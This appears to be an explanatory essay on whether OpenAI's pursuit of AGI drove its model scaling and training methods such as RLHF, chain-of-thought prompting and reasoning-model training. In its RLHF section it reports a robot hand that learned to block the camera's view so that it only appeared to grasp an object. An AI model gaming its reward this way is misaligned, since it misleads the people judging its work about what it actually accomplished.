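OpenAI says it raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors as a nonprofit. In March 2019 OpenAI (2019) announced a new company, OpenAI LP, because it expected to need billions of dollars for cloud computing, staff and AI supercomputers. The first investors could earn up to 100 times their investment, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit, which kept control. OpenAI LP would develop "new AI technologies, not commercial products", and it hoped to work out how to make a return only after it had created safe AGI.

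Microsoft invested $1 billion that July. When it announced the deal, OpenAI wrote that selling a product was the obvious way to cover its costs but would change its focus, so it planned to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" instead. In October, Altman told a conference that OpenAI would probably need "more capital than any non-profit has ever raised" (Fortune, 2019).

An independent lab without the goal of AGI would also have struggled to pay for computing power. Fortune (2019) pointed out in another article that many corporate labs belonged to companies with their own cloud businesses and did not pay market rates for computing, while OpenAI did. This explains why OpenAI needed outside money, but not why it needed billions after training GPT-2 with donated funds.

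Irpan (2020), in *So Hey, That Open AI LP Thing*, judged the new company "consistent with the belief that AGI could happen sometime in the near-term" through a lot of computing power and a few new insights. He noticed that most people who found the change reasonable took near-term AGI seriously. However, the change is also consistent with the founders wanting to get rich. In September 2017, while negotiating an earlier plan for a for-profit company, Sutskever and Brockman admitted to Musk and Altman that the prospect of a financial return within two or three years had been driving their decisions, an attitude they called wrong.

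OpenAI's estimates of how much capital it needed kept rising. In a December 2024 post, soon after raising $6.6 billion, it wrote that it again needed "more capital than we imagined". Fortune (2024) counted as many mentions of capital and investors in the post as mentions of AGI.

### The scaling laws

A scaling law is a measured formula for how a model's prediction error falls as its size, data or computing power grows. To find such formulas for language, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers with anywhere from 768 to 1.5 billion weights. The shape of the network hardly mattered. They could change the ratio of its width to its depth by a factor of 40 and the loss would move by only a few percent. Size mattered much more, and its effect followed a power law:

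$$L(N) = \left(\frac{N_c}{N}\right)^{\alpha_N}$$

Here $L$ is the loss on text that the model did not train on, and $N$ is the number of weights, excluding those that only encode the vocabulary and word positions. The exponent $\alpha_N$, about 0.076, determines how quickly the loss falls as $N$ grows. The constant $N_c$, about $8.8 \times 10^{13}$, depends on how the researchers split text into tokens. The formula assumes that the model has plenty of data and trains until it has almost stopped improving.

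For a model the size of GPT-2, with $N = 1.5 \times 10^9$, the formula gives a loss of about 2.30. A model with ten times as many weights has a loss of 1.93, which is 16 percent lower, because $10^{-0.076} \approx 0.84$. The next tenfold increase cuts the loss by another 16 percent, to 1.62. Each tenfold increase takes at least ten times as much compute as the one before and lowers the loss by less, 0.37 the first time and 0.31 the second.

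The regularity was more useful than the exponent to a lab deciding whether to spend millions of dollars, because researchers could train a series of small, cheap models, draw a line through their losses and estimate how well a large one would do. Kaplan and colleagues also advised that a lab with ten times the computing power should make its model more than five times larger but use less than twice as much data.

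GPT-3 was still a risk despite the law. It was over 100 times larger than the biggest model Kaplan and colleagues had tested, and they expected their formulas to break down at around a trillion weights and 10,000 petaflop-days of computing, give or take a factor of ten. (A petaflop-day is $10^{15}$ operations a second for a day.) GPT-3 took about 3,600 petaflop-days to train, so it was approaching the scale at which OpenAI's own researchers expected the formulas to fail.

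Researchers also did not need to be pursuing AGI to discover scaling laws. In 2017 Joel Hestness and colleagues at Baidu, a Chinese search company, found similar power laws in translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition. Kaplan and colleagues described that work as perhaps the closest to their own. Despite having this evidence early, Baidu did not build a model like GPT-3.

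### DeepMind's correction

Two years later, DeepMind found that labs had been following bad advice about how to divide their computing budgets between model size and training data. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained over 400 models and concluded that the two should grow in equal proportion. With ten times the computing power, a lab should make both about 3.2 times larger.

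Hoffmann and colleagues traced much of the disagreement to the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the weights. Developers usually lower it gradually, and a model does best if the rate reaches its minimum just as the data runs out. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same schedule for every run. When they measured the loss partway through a run, the rate was still high, so the model did worse than one whose schedule matched that smaller amount of data. This distorted their estimate of how much a model improves with more data. Many of their models were also very small, with fewer than 100 million weights.

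Hoffmann and colleagues split the loss into three parts:

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

$D$ is the number of training tokens. $E$ is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is not fully predictable. The second term is the extra loss from having too few weights, and the third is the extra loss from having too little data. The constants $A$, $B$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ come from fitting the formula to the experiments.

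DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion weights and trained on 300 billion tokens. The published constants give it a penalty of 0.05 for size and 0.25 for data, which add to $E = 1.69$ for a loss of 1.99. Gopher had too little data for its size. DeepMind used about the same computing power to train Chinchilla, with 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion tokens. Its penalties are 0.08 and 0.16, for a loss of 1.94. Chinchilla also beat Gopher by more than seven percentage points on MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects. In 2024, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI found errors in the constants, but their corrected fit still supported Chinchilla's ratio of about 20 tokens per weight.

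GPT-3 was trained on fewer than two tokens per weight. At Chinchilla's ratio, OpenAI could have used the same computing power to train a model with about 50 billion weights on a trillion tokens, and the formula predicts that this model would have been better. So part of the jump in size came from a flawed measurement. Computing power is a fairer measure of OpenAI's ambition, and by that measure the jump was still large. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, reports in an appendix that training the model took 3,640 petaflop-days, compared with 382 for the largest version of Google's T5.

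Researchers now treat scaling laws with more caution. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes them as local empirical models because the slope can change between experimental settings. Developers also have good reasons to ignore the ratio of 20 tokens per weight. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that this ratio gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget but ignores the cost of running the model afterwards. Many developers train smaller models for much longer because smaller models are cheaper to run. Meta, for example, trained the smallest version of Llama 3 in 2024 on roughly 1,900 tokens per weight. The expected number of users therefore affects how large a model should be, whether or not its developer is pursuing AGI. Pretraining loss also does not capture the gains from reinforcement learning, so a lab's total spending can grow a great deal without following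 any of these formulas.

### Growth without a mission

The largest published language models of 2019 and early 2020 (excluding designs that use only part of the network for each token) came from four organisations.

| Model | Developer | Published | Weights | Increase over previous largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | OpenAI | February 2019 | 1.5 billion | – |
| Megatron-LM | Nvidia | September 2019 | 8.3 billion | 5.5 times |
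| T5 | Google | October 2019 | 11 billion | 1.3 times |
| Turing-NLG | Microsoft | February 2020 | 17 billion | 1.5 times |
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | May 2020 | 175 billion | 10.3 times |

Nvidia sells GPUs, and its customers had begun to work with models too large for the memory of one GPU. In *Megatron-LM*, Nvidia researchers Shoeybi, Patwary and colleagues (2019) split the big tables of numbers inside each layer among several GPUs, which each did part of the multiplication and then combined their results. The GPUs had to combine results only twice per layer when making a prediction and twice more when learning from it. On 512 GPUs, the system ran at 76 percent of the speed that perfect scaling from one GPU would have given. The researchers wanted to improve results in language processing and give others the tools to go further, and Nvidia benefits from both because it sells GPUs.

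Google's researchers had an academic motive. In *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer*, Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues (2019) wanted to compare the many competing ways of pretraining a model and adapting it to tasks. In one experiment, they tested how best to use four times as much computing power, a question close to the one Kaplan and colleagues answered three months later. They found that a larger model usually helped more than longer training alone, and scaled up their model, T5, accordingly.

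Microsoft had products in mind for Turing-NLG. BigDATAwire's *Microsoft Details Massive, 17-Billion Parameter Language Model* (2020) mentioned conversational agents and question answering among the model's uses. The model also wrote the opening summary of Microsoft's announcement, *Turing-NLG*.

These companies were not entirely independent of OpenAI. Nvidia copied the design of GPT-2 for its largest model, and Microsoft had already invested in OpenAI. Even so, they had enough reason to build larger models without the goal of AGI. Published results showed that larger models did better on useful tasks, and the chips and software to train them were improving quickly.

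Their reasons do not obviously justify a tenfold increase in three months. From GPT-2 to Turing-NLG, the largest model grew about 11 times in a year. At that rate, a model the size of GPT-3 would have arrived in early 2021, about eight months later than GPT-3 did. This is a rough estimate from a handful of models, but it is consistent with when other developers caught up. Other developers, including Huawei, the South Korean internet company Naver and the Israeli start-up AI21 Labs, did not announce comparable models until the spring and summer of 2021. By then GPT-3 had shown that such a model was worth building, and without it they might well have waited longer.

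### The hardware lottery

Another explanation is the available hardware. In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) argued that a research idea can succeed because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than the alternatives. Her main example is the revival of neural networks. Researchers had most of the algorithms they needed by the end of the 1980s but had to wait for GPUs, which manufacturers had developed for graphics and video games. In 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later another team did the same with two processor cores and four GPUs.

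Chip design then reinforces a method's success. Hooker estimated that a new chip takes two to three years and $30–80 million to develop, so manufacturers design for methods that already have paying users. Unusual methods run slowly on those chips and look worse than they are. Her example was capsule networks, an image-recognition design that ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but terribly on specialised ones. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that the dominance of transformers could likewise lead developers to neglect alternatives such as text diffusion, which refines a passage repeatedly instead of writing one token at a time.

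The hardware lottery explains well why so many organisations were enlarging the same kind of network at the same time, but it explains poorly why OpenAI enlarged its network most. In July 2017 Sutskever estimated that Google Brain, one of Google's AI research groups, had around 100,000 GPUs, against OpenAI's 600. Google also designed its own AI chips and trained T5 on machines with 1,024 of them. If access to suitable hardware had been the deciding factor, Google would have built GPT-3. Somebody still had to decide to spend that much on one model, and Hooker herself describes the race for size as a bet that several major labs were making.

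Labs also influence the hardware. In reply to Hooker's account of the hardware lottery, *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) argues that researchers can design algorithms for future machines and so create a market for them. OpenAI's leaders wanted more direct control over hardware because of their beliefs about AGI. In 2017 they discussed merging with the chip start-up Cerebras, and Sutskever hoped that exclusive access to its chips would put OpenAI far ahead of its competitors. In January 2018 Brockman listed custom hardware and a massive data centre among the three things that OpenAI had to build within three years.

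### Why OpenAI made the jump

The journalist Karen Hao visited OpenAI for MIT Technology Review and published her account in February 2020, three months before GPT-3. She wrote that AI researchers disagreed about whether scaling up and combining existing techniques would lead to AGI, or whether AGI needed an entirely new approach. Most researchers were somewhere in between, but OpenAI firmly favored scaling. Its Foresight team tested how much existing algorithms improved with more data and computing power. According to Hao, the lab's leaders thought the results confirmed their strategy, and kept the findings secret for about six months because they considered them a competitive advantage.

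OpenAI was confident in scale, but some of its own people were sceptical about learning from pure language until GPT-2 changed their minds, according to Dario Amodei, then its research director. He told Hao that the lab was betting on several routes to AGI. This fits the emails. OpenAI's leaders had decided to buy a lot of computing power before they knew what to use it for, and GPT-2 gave them a promising use.

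Brown and colleagues did not appeal to AGI when they justified GPT-3 to other scientists. Their introduction gave three reasons for wanting a model that needs no further training for each new task: collecting thousands of labelled examples for every task is impractical, training on a narrow set of examples can teach a model misleading patterns, and people can usually pick up a language task from a brief instruction or a few demonstrations. They suspected that a model's ability to learn tasks this way would improve with size. To test this, they put between zero and about 100 worked examples in the text given to the model and left its weights unchanged.

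GPT-3 correctly answered 64.3 percent of the questions in a trivia test without examples and 71.2 percent with them, which beat systems trained specifically for the task. Larger models also tended to benefit more from examples. GPT-3 still did badly on several other tests, including some of reading comprehension. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) describes a workshop on GPT-3 where one participant said the model's improvement with scale "feels like a law of physics or thermodynamics". Another compared the effort to a particle accelerator, as Sutskever had three years earlier.

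Like GPT-2, GPT-3 suited a lab that wanted one general system better than it suited a business with a known task. Hooker cites an estimate that its training alone cost more than $12 million, about as much as Sutskever had wanted in 2017 to buy 5,000 GPUs. That would have been close to a tenth of all the donations the nonprofit had ever received.

Commercial hopes could also explain the decision. A flexible model might serve thousands of businesses, and OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3 in June 2020, only 15 months after saying that it would not focus on products. Microsoft, which supplied the computers for GPT-3, presumably cared more about its cloud business than about AGI. But Microsoft's own researchers had a similar commercial incentive and stopped at 17 billion weights. OpenAI's leaders had argued for years that AGI required exponentially more computing power, and they had declined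 to focus on products, the obvious way to earn money, so that they could concentrate on building AGI. The goal of AGI is therefore the best explanation for why OpenAI took such a large step so early. The scaling laws made the risk seem acceptable, and Microsoft made the step affordable.

The AGI goal would not have been enough to make labs scale language models further without the belief about computing power. DeepMind shared the goal and could use Google's chips, but its Gopher model came a year and a half after OpenAI's GPT-3.

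## Which training methods came from work aimed at AGI?

OpenAI trained GPT-3 only to continue text. A user who typed a question might get an answer or a list of similar questions, since both often follow a question on the web. Developers needed further training methods to turn such a model into an assistant, make it good at hard mathematics and let it operate a computer. Some of these methods came from people thinking about AGI, and others came from people who wanted faster software, better test scores or a more entertaining game.

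### Learning from human preferences

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model using a reward learned from people's comparisons of its outputs. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg, introduced its modern form in June 2017.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) addresses a weakness of reinforcement learning, which is that somebody has to write the reward as a formula. This is easy for a video game with a score but much harder for the paper's example of a robot that scrambles eggs, and a crude formula may reward behaviour that nobody wants. The paper links this difficulty to concerns about misalignment between people's values and the objectives of AI systems, citing Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* among other works. In OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences*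 (2017), the lab's safety team called the method a step towards safe AI and planned more work with DeepMind on "long-term AI safety". *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017) also introduced it as part of DeepMind's safety research. But Christiano and colleagues had an ordinary scientific motive too, because removing the need to write a formula would let researchers use reinforcement learning on many more problems.

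Their method has three parts that run at the same time. An agent acts in a simulated world, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to earn more predicted reward. Software selects pairs of video clips of the agent, each one or two seconds long, and a person picks the better clip in each pair. A second network, the reward model, adjusts its predictions to fit the person's choices. It gives every moment of a clip a reward, and estimates the probability that the person will prefer clip 1 to clip 2 as

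$$\hat{P}(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}}$$

where $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the total predicted rewards of the two clips. If $R_1$ is 2 and $R_2$ is 1, the probability is 0.73. The loss is then 0.31 if the person picks clip 1 and 1.31 if the person picks clip 2. This is the cross-entropy loss of pretraining, applied to a choice between two clips instead of a choice among thousands of tokens. Chess ratings work similarly, since the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other.

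A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 human judgments, which took less than an hour of one person's time. The researchers also spent two hours writing a reward formula for the same trick, and it produced a clumsier flip. Training on human judgments failed in another case, where a robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned to move between the object and the camera so that it only appeared to be grasping it.

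Earlier researchers had trained agents on people's preferences, mostly in much simpler settings. Christiano and colleagues described their contribution as scaling the approach up to modern neural networks.

### From robots to assistants

In mid-2017 Alec Radford helped Paul Christiano build an RLHF prototype with a recurrent language model, but it did not look promising enough to scale up. By 2019 OpenAI had GPT-2, and Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues applied RLHF to the 774-million-parameter version in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. They argued that people often express complex values in language, so learning rewards for language was "a key to making RL practical and safe for real-world tasks".

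People read four continuations of a passage and picked the best one. With only 5,000 such judgments, Ziegler and colleagues trained a model to continue stories in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style. People preferred its writing to the original model's 86 percent of the time. A model that pursues the reward too hard can drift into nonsense that the reward model happens to like, so the researchers subtracted a penalty:

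$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)}$$

Here $x$ is the passage, $y$ is the continuation, $r$ is the learned reward, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The new and original models give the continuation probabilities $\pi$ and $\rho$, respectively. If the new model is ten times as likely as the original to write a certain sentence, it loses $2.3\beta$ of reward. The idea for the penalty came from Natasha Jaques and colleagues, who had worked on generating music and dialogue.

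Ziegler and colleagues used 60,000 human judgments to train models to summarise articles. The result was what they called "smart copiers", models that copied whole sentences but skipped irrelevant openings. Some of the people judging the summaries may have used copying as a quick sign of accuracy, in which case the models learned that shortcut along with the judges' preferences.

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) then turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT, the direct forerunner of ChatGPT. They hired about 40 contractors and first trained GPT-3 to imitate good answers that the contractors had written. Next, contractors ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt. The researchers split each ranking into pairs and trained a reward model on them, using essentially the same formula that Christiano and colleagues had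 used for video clips. Finally, they used reinforcement learning to raise the reward predicted for the model's answers, with a penalty like the one Ziegler and colleagues had used.

Contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times as large. In comparisons with GPT-3, they preferred the full-sized InstructGPT 85 percent of the time, and 71 percent of the time when GPT-3 had examples in its prompt. The reinforcement learning run for the largest model used 60 petaflop-days, less than 2 percent of the computation OpenAI used to train GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that aligning existing models was a better investment than training larger ones, at least for their customers' tasks.

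OpenAI's alignment team ran the InstructGPT project. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they wanted methods that would also work for future AI systems, and that several proposals for aligning superhuman systems used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) as a building block. Their data came mainly from prompts that customers had typed into OpenAI's public test page for its models. By 2022, the same experiment could both serve safety research and improve a product.

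Of the methods now in wide use, RLHF has the best-documented connection with AGI. Its developers explained their safety motive in 2017, years before chatbots became commercial products, and described the technique that OpenAI later used. Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, calls it "key to training early AI assistants". Without the safety motive, someone would probably still have developed it for language models. In 2019 Florian Böhm and colleagues, mostly academics, independently trained a reward model on human ratings to improve summaries. InstructGPT's first step, imitation of good answers, also produced much of the improvement by itself, so a company without RLHF could have built a passable assistant. Concern about advanced AI most likely brought RLHF to language models sooner and meant that a team of researchers was ready to use it when GPT-3 arrived.

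### Working through problems in steps

Chain-of-thought prompting gets a model to write out intermediate steps before its answer. *NN Inner Monologue*, on the website of the writer Gwern Branwen, credits its discovery to early users of GPT-3 and players of AI Dungeon, a text adventure game built on the model. In July 2020 they noticed that the model failed at simple multiplication but could often succeed if they wrote a dialogue in which a character worked through the problem. The journalist Alex Reisner traced the technique to gamers on the message board 4chan, and argued in The Atlantic in April 2026 that the AI industry had copied it.

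Writing out steps helps a model because each step is easier than the whole problem. Small improvements on each step also compound, because one mistake can ruin the steps that follow. A model that gets each step right 90 percent of the time solves a five-step problem about 59 percent of the time ($0.9^5$). If it gets each step right 99 percent of the time, it solves the problem about 95 percent of the time.

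Academic work followed. *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) describes "scratchpads", which Maxwell Nye and colleagues used to help models work through computations, especially in computer programs. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) named the better-known method in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They worked at Google on an ordinary research problem, the poor performance of larger models on arithmetic and common-sense questions. They put eight worked examples in the prompt. In one, Roger starts with 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3, so he has 5 + 6 = 11. With these examples, Google's largest model solved 57 percent of school-level word problems, up from 18 percent.

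Wei and colleagues also tested why the method worked. A model that wrote a row of dots before answering did no better than one that answered immediately, so more time to compute was not enough. Giving the explanation after the answer didn't help either; the model needed to write the steps first. The benefit appeared only in models with around 100 billion weights or more, so researchers could not have found it without very large models, which OpenAI had built first for reasons closely connected with AGI.

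### Rewards for correct answers

A prompt can only draw out abilities a model already has, while reinforcement learning can improve them. The model writes many solutions to a problem, software checks the final answers, and training makes the model more likely to reason in the ways that led to correct ones. Nobody has to write example reasoning or train a second model to judge the reasoning.

Two groups used the basic idea behind OpenAI's reasoning models before those models existed, and neither needed a plan for AGI to do so. In early 2022 Eric Zelikman and colleagues at Stanford and Google had a model write explanations, kept those that led to correct answers, and trained the model on them. Later that year researchers at Salesforce rewarded a model for writing programs that passed tests.

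OpenAI pursued the idea on a larger scale, and some of its researchers said in advance that they wanted generality. Noam Brown, who had built champion poker programs, announced when he joined in July 2023 that he would try to make the reasoning methods he had used in games "truly general". In November, Reuters reported that some OpenAI staff saw Q*, a project that could solve school mathematics problems, as a possible breakthrough towards AGI. Reuters later reported that OpenAI had renamed the project Strawberry. Strawberry led to o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, and Brown and two colleagues discussed how in an interview with Sequoia Capital, an investor in OpenAI.

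Pachocki has since written that an internal project called RLSlow made him confident in mid-2023 that OpenAI could scale up the training of models that form their own chains of thought. He recalls spending that night at the office with a colleague, thinking about "machines meaningfully smarter than ourselves" and not about test scores or products. He wrote this three years later, in an essay warning about the dangers of such machines, so he may remember the events as neater than they were. But Brown's announcement and the Reuters report, both from 2023, make his account more believable.

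OpenAI released an early version of o1 in September 2024. The company reported that o1 answered 74 percent of questions correctly on its first attempt at AIME, a demanding American school mathematics contest, compared with 12 percent for GPT-4o. Its accuracy improved further when OpenAI trained it for longer or let it spend longer on each question.

OpenAI kept most of the method secret, but the Chinese lab DeepSeek published its own in January 2025. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes R1-Zero, an experimental model that DeepSeek trained without any human examples of reasoning. DeepSeek thought that such examples were expensive and might stop the model from finding better ways to reason. The lab rewarded the model only for correct answers and for separating its reasoning from its final answer.

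At each training step, R1-Zero wrote 16 solutions to each of 32 problems. The training algorithm compared the reward $r_i$ of each solution with those of the others for the same problem:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_{16})}$$

A positive $A_i$ makes the model more likely to write that solution again, and a negative one makes it less likely. Suppose 4 of the 16 solutions are correct and receive 1 point, while the others receive 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct solution scores 1.73 and each wrong one scores −0.58. A correct solution has a larger effect on a problem the model usually fails than on an easy one. If all 16 solutions receive the same reward, the model learns nothing from the comparison. DeepSeek originally developed this algorithm to simplify training and save computing power.

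R1-Zero's score on AIME rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent during training, and to 86.7 percent when the researchers took its most common answer from several attempts. Its solutions grew longer, and it began to check its work and try other approaches without being shown examples. It also mixed English and Chinese in the same solution and was poor at tasks such as general writing. DeepSeek addressed these problems in the finished model, R1, by adding thousands of readable examples and a later round of training that included rewards based on preferences. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) explains that DeepSeek added the preference rewards only after the model's reasoning was solid. These rewards are easier to exploit than rewards for correct answers, and DeepSeek used them for only the last 400 steps.

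The method spread quickly. By April 2025 Alibaba had released eight models with a reasoning mode that users could turn on or off (*ChatGPT Grovels, Qwen3 Takes on DeepSeek-R1, Johnson & Johnson Reveals AI Strategy*). That December Willison (2025) quoted Andrej Karpathy as saying that training on automatically checkable rewards had become the "de facto new major stage" of making a language model. It is a standard part of building leading models in 2026. The Transcript Desk's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code* introduces an interview in which Pachocki discusses extending reinforcement learning to longer tasks whose results are harder to check. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2026), the AI researcher Melanie Mitchell says that reasoning training improves models' answers, but that the written reasoning steps do not necessarily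 match what happens inside the model.

Reasoning models have a mixed origin. Gamers and language researchers discovered that models do better when they write out their steps, and academics had begun to train models on the steps that worked. OpenAI's researchers, who wanted general reasoning, turned these methods into a major stage of training. Other developers followed within months of o1, but they had its example to follow, so their speed is weak evidence of how soon they would have done it alone.

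### Agents that use a computer

In December 2016 OpenAI released Universe, a collection of more than a thousand games, websites and other programs for training AI agents. An agent received the pixels on a screen as input and controlled a virtual keyboard and mouse. OpenAI wanted to train one agent on any task a person can do with a computer. It said that an agent able to use its past experience to master unfamiliar programs quickly would be a major step towards general intelligence. This approach followed more directly from a definition of AGI than any other method discussed here.

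Training agents in OpenAI's Universe went badly, partly because its programs ran in real time, so researchers could not speed them up to give agents more practice. The larger problem was that the agents started with no knowledge of the world. Suppose a task takes five clicks, and each random click has a 1 in 100 chance of being right. The agent would succeed about once in 10 billion attempts, which would take more than 3,000 years at ten seconds each. Until it succeeds, it gets no reward and has nothing to learn from. Karpathy, who had worked on web-browsing agents at OpenAI, said in a 2025 interview that the lab had tried to build such agents far too early, before it had networks with enough understanding of the world. OpenAI replaced Universe in 2018 with a collection of old console games that ran much faster.

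Language models supplied the missing knowledge because they had been trained on millions of web pages. Such a model can usually predict what a "Submit" button does and what to type in a box marked "Departure date". It will complete some tasks in its first few attempts, and reinforcement learning can then build on those successes. OpenAI first gave GPT-3 a text-only web browser in 2021 and used human demonstrations and comparisons to train it to answer questions more accurately.

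Once models could also interpret images, developers could return to Universe's original design. In October 2024, Anthropic released a version of its model Claude that used screenshots, a mouse and a keyboard. It completed 14.9 percent of the tasks in OSWorld, a test of everyday computer use on which people score about 72 percent. Three months later, OpenAI's agent Operator scored 38.1 percent on the same test. In September 2026, Pachocki wrote that reasoning models operate computers and carry out research projects.

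The 2016 aim therefore outlasted the failed method, but it's unclear whether the aim brought the method back. Companies such as UiPath had sold software that clicks through office programs for years, so a business with no interest in AGI had good reason to build a more flexible version. OpenAI presented Operator mainly as a way to save people time and help businesses reach customers. Universe is good evidence that the goal of AGI led to a project in 2016, but weaker evidence about why the industry took up the same project eight years later.

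### Methods from efficiency and language research

Many other parts of a modern language model have no visible connection with AGI. Mixture of experts dates from 1991, when Robert Jacobs and colleagues divided a task among several small networks so that learning one part would interfere less with learning another. Noam Shazeer and colleagues at Google adapted the idea to large language and translation models in 2017. They wanted to add weights without increasing the computing needed for each word in proportion. A small network called a router chooses a few "experts" for each token and combines their outputs:

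$$y = \sum_{i \in \text{chosen}} g_i(x)\, E_i(x)$$

$E_i(x)$ is the output of expert $i$, and $g_i(x)$ is the importance the router assigns to it. The other experts are not run on that token. DeepSeek's R1 has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion for each token. Two of Alibaba's eight models have the same kind of design, and the larger uses 22 billion of its 235 billion weights per token.

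FlashAttention makes transformers faster without changing their results. For a passage of 8,000 tokens, a transformer's table of comparison scores has 64 million entries. Standard software wrote this table to a GPU's main memory and read it back, which often took longer than the arithmetic. In 2022 Tri Dao and colleagues, mostly at Stanford, divided the table into blocks small enough for the much faster memory on the chip. The softmax function needs the total of each row, so their program keeps a running total and corrects its earlier results as it processes each block, without ever storing the whole table. They trained GPT-2 up to three times faster and explained the work entirely in terms of speed, memory and longer inputs. Developers now routinely use FlashAttention or software based on it.

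Instruction tuning is closer to RLHF, and shows that a lab's circumstances can matter as much as its goal. In 2021, researchers at Google and in BigScience, an open collaboration, separately rewrote dozens of existing language datasets as instructions and trained models to follow them. They wanted the models to do better on language tasks outside their training. Google's model was called FLAN, and BigScience's was called T0.

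Ouyang and colleagues trained versions of GPT-3 on the FLAN and T0 collections and compared them with InstructGPT. Contractors preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN version 78 percent of the time and to the T0 version 79 percent. Much of the difference probably came from the data. The public datasets mostly contained tasks that software can mark, such as classification and short questions. Those tasks made up only about 18 percent of requests from OpenAI's customers, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57 percent. Even a version of GPT-3 trained only to imitate contractors' answers did slightly better than the FLAN and T0 versions. OpenAI's alignment team had a safety motive that the other groups lacked, but it also had customers whose requests it could study.

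| Method | Original problem | Stated motive | Present use |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | Goals that people can judge but not write as a formula | Safe advanced AI, and wider use of reinforcement learning | Shaping assistants' behaviour, often with AI as the judge |
| Chain-of-thought prompting | Mistakes in multi-step problems | Entertainment, then better test results | The written steps of reasoning models |
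| Reinforcement learning on checkable answers | Improving reasoning without human examples | General reasoning at OpenAI, better problem-solving elsewhere | A major stage of training |
| Computer-using agents | One agent for any task on a computer | General intelligence | Agents that operate ordinary software |
| Mixture of experts | Interference between tasks, then the cost of large models | Efficiency | Many of the largest models |
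| FlashAttention | Slow movement of data in GPUs | Speed and longer inputs | Training and running transformers |
| Instruction tuning | Tasks that a model has not practised | Better performance on language tasks | An early step in training assistants |

### The limits of stated motives

Researchers describe their motives differently to different audiences. Ziegler and colleagues wrote about making reinforcement learning safe in their summary, but in their introduction they said they were motivated by language tasks without enough labelled data. Both motives were probably real. Brown and colleagues did not mention AGI as a reason for building GPT-3, although AGI mattered a great deal to OpenAI's leaders. The absence of AGI from a technical paper is therefore weak evidence that nobody involved was thinking about it. Researchers at an AGI lab also have a reason to connect their favourite project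 with the lab's mission when they ask for computing power.

Knowing why researchers developed a method also doesn't show that the method depended on that motive. Christiano and colleagues clearly cared about advanced AI, but Böhm and colleagues reached a similar method while trying to summarise articles. A lab may also adopt a method for reasons its inventors never had. OpenAI can use faster attention in pursuit of AGI even though Dao and colleagues only discussed efficiency, and a bank can use RLHF to make its customer-service chatbot more polite.

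## At OpenAI today, does the goal or the product set priorities?

OpenAI began as a research lab without a product. Its president, Greg Brockman, said in Big Technology's *Greg Brockman On OpenAI's Plan To Win* that ChatGPT had about a billion users by June 2026. Serving those users takes the same chips that OpenAI's researchers need. In *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, he told Tae Kim that the company's most intense internal conversations are about who gets computing power. OpenAI's leaders have also said which research they put first, so outsiders can compare their stated priorities with what the company does.

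### The plan of June 2026

On 8 June 2026 OpenAI published *Built for broad benefit* (also titled *Built to benefit everyone*), a plan by its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Altman and Pachocki (2026) divided the company's history into three phases. OpenAI started by doing research towards AGI, then became a product company once that research was useful in the real world. In the current phase, they wrote, the main question is how to make advanced AI cheap, safe and easy enough for every person and organisation to use. They called frontier capability "only part of the job" and said that turning it into useful tools was the bigger task.

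They then gave OpenAI's three current goals: to build an automated AI researcher, which would carry out AI research projects largely by itself; to speed up science and economic growth; and to give everyone on Earth a "personal AGI".

Altman and Pachocki did not define "personal AGI". The Decoder's *OpenAI targets full-scale autonomous AI researcher by early 2028* reports that at a presentation in October 2025 they talked about an assistant for work and everyday life, connected to ChatGPT, a web browser and future devices. In the phrase "personal AGI", AGI means a product that people will use, which is quite different from the Charter's definition. Altman and Pachocki also wrote that automating everything would be unfulfilling and dangerous.

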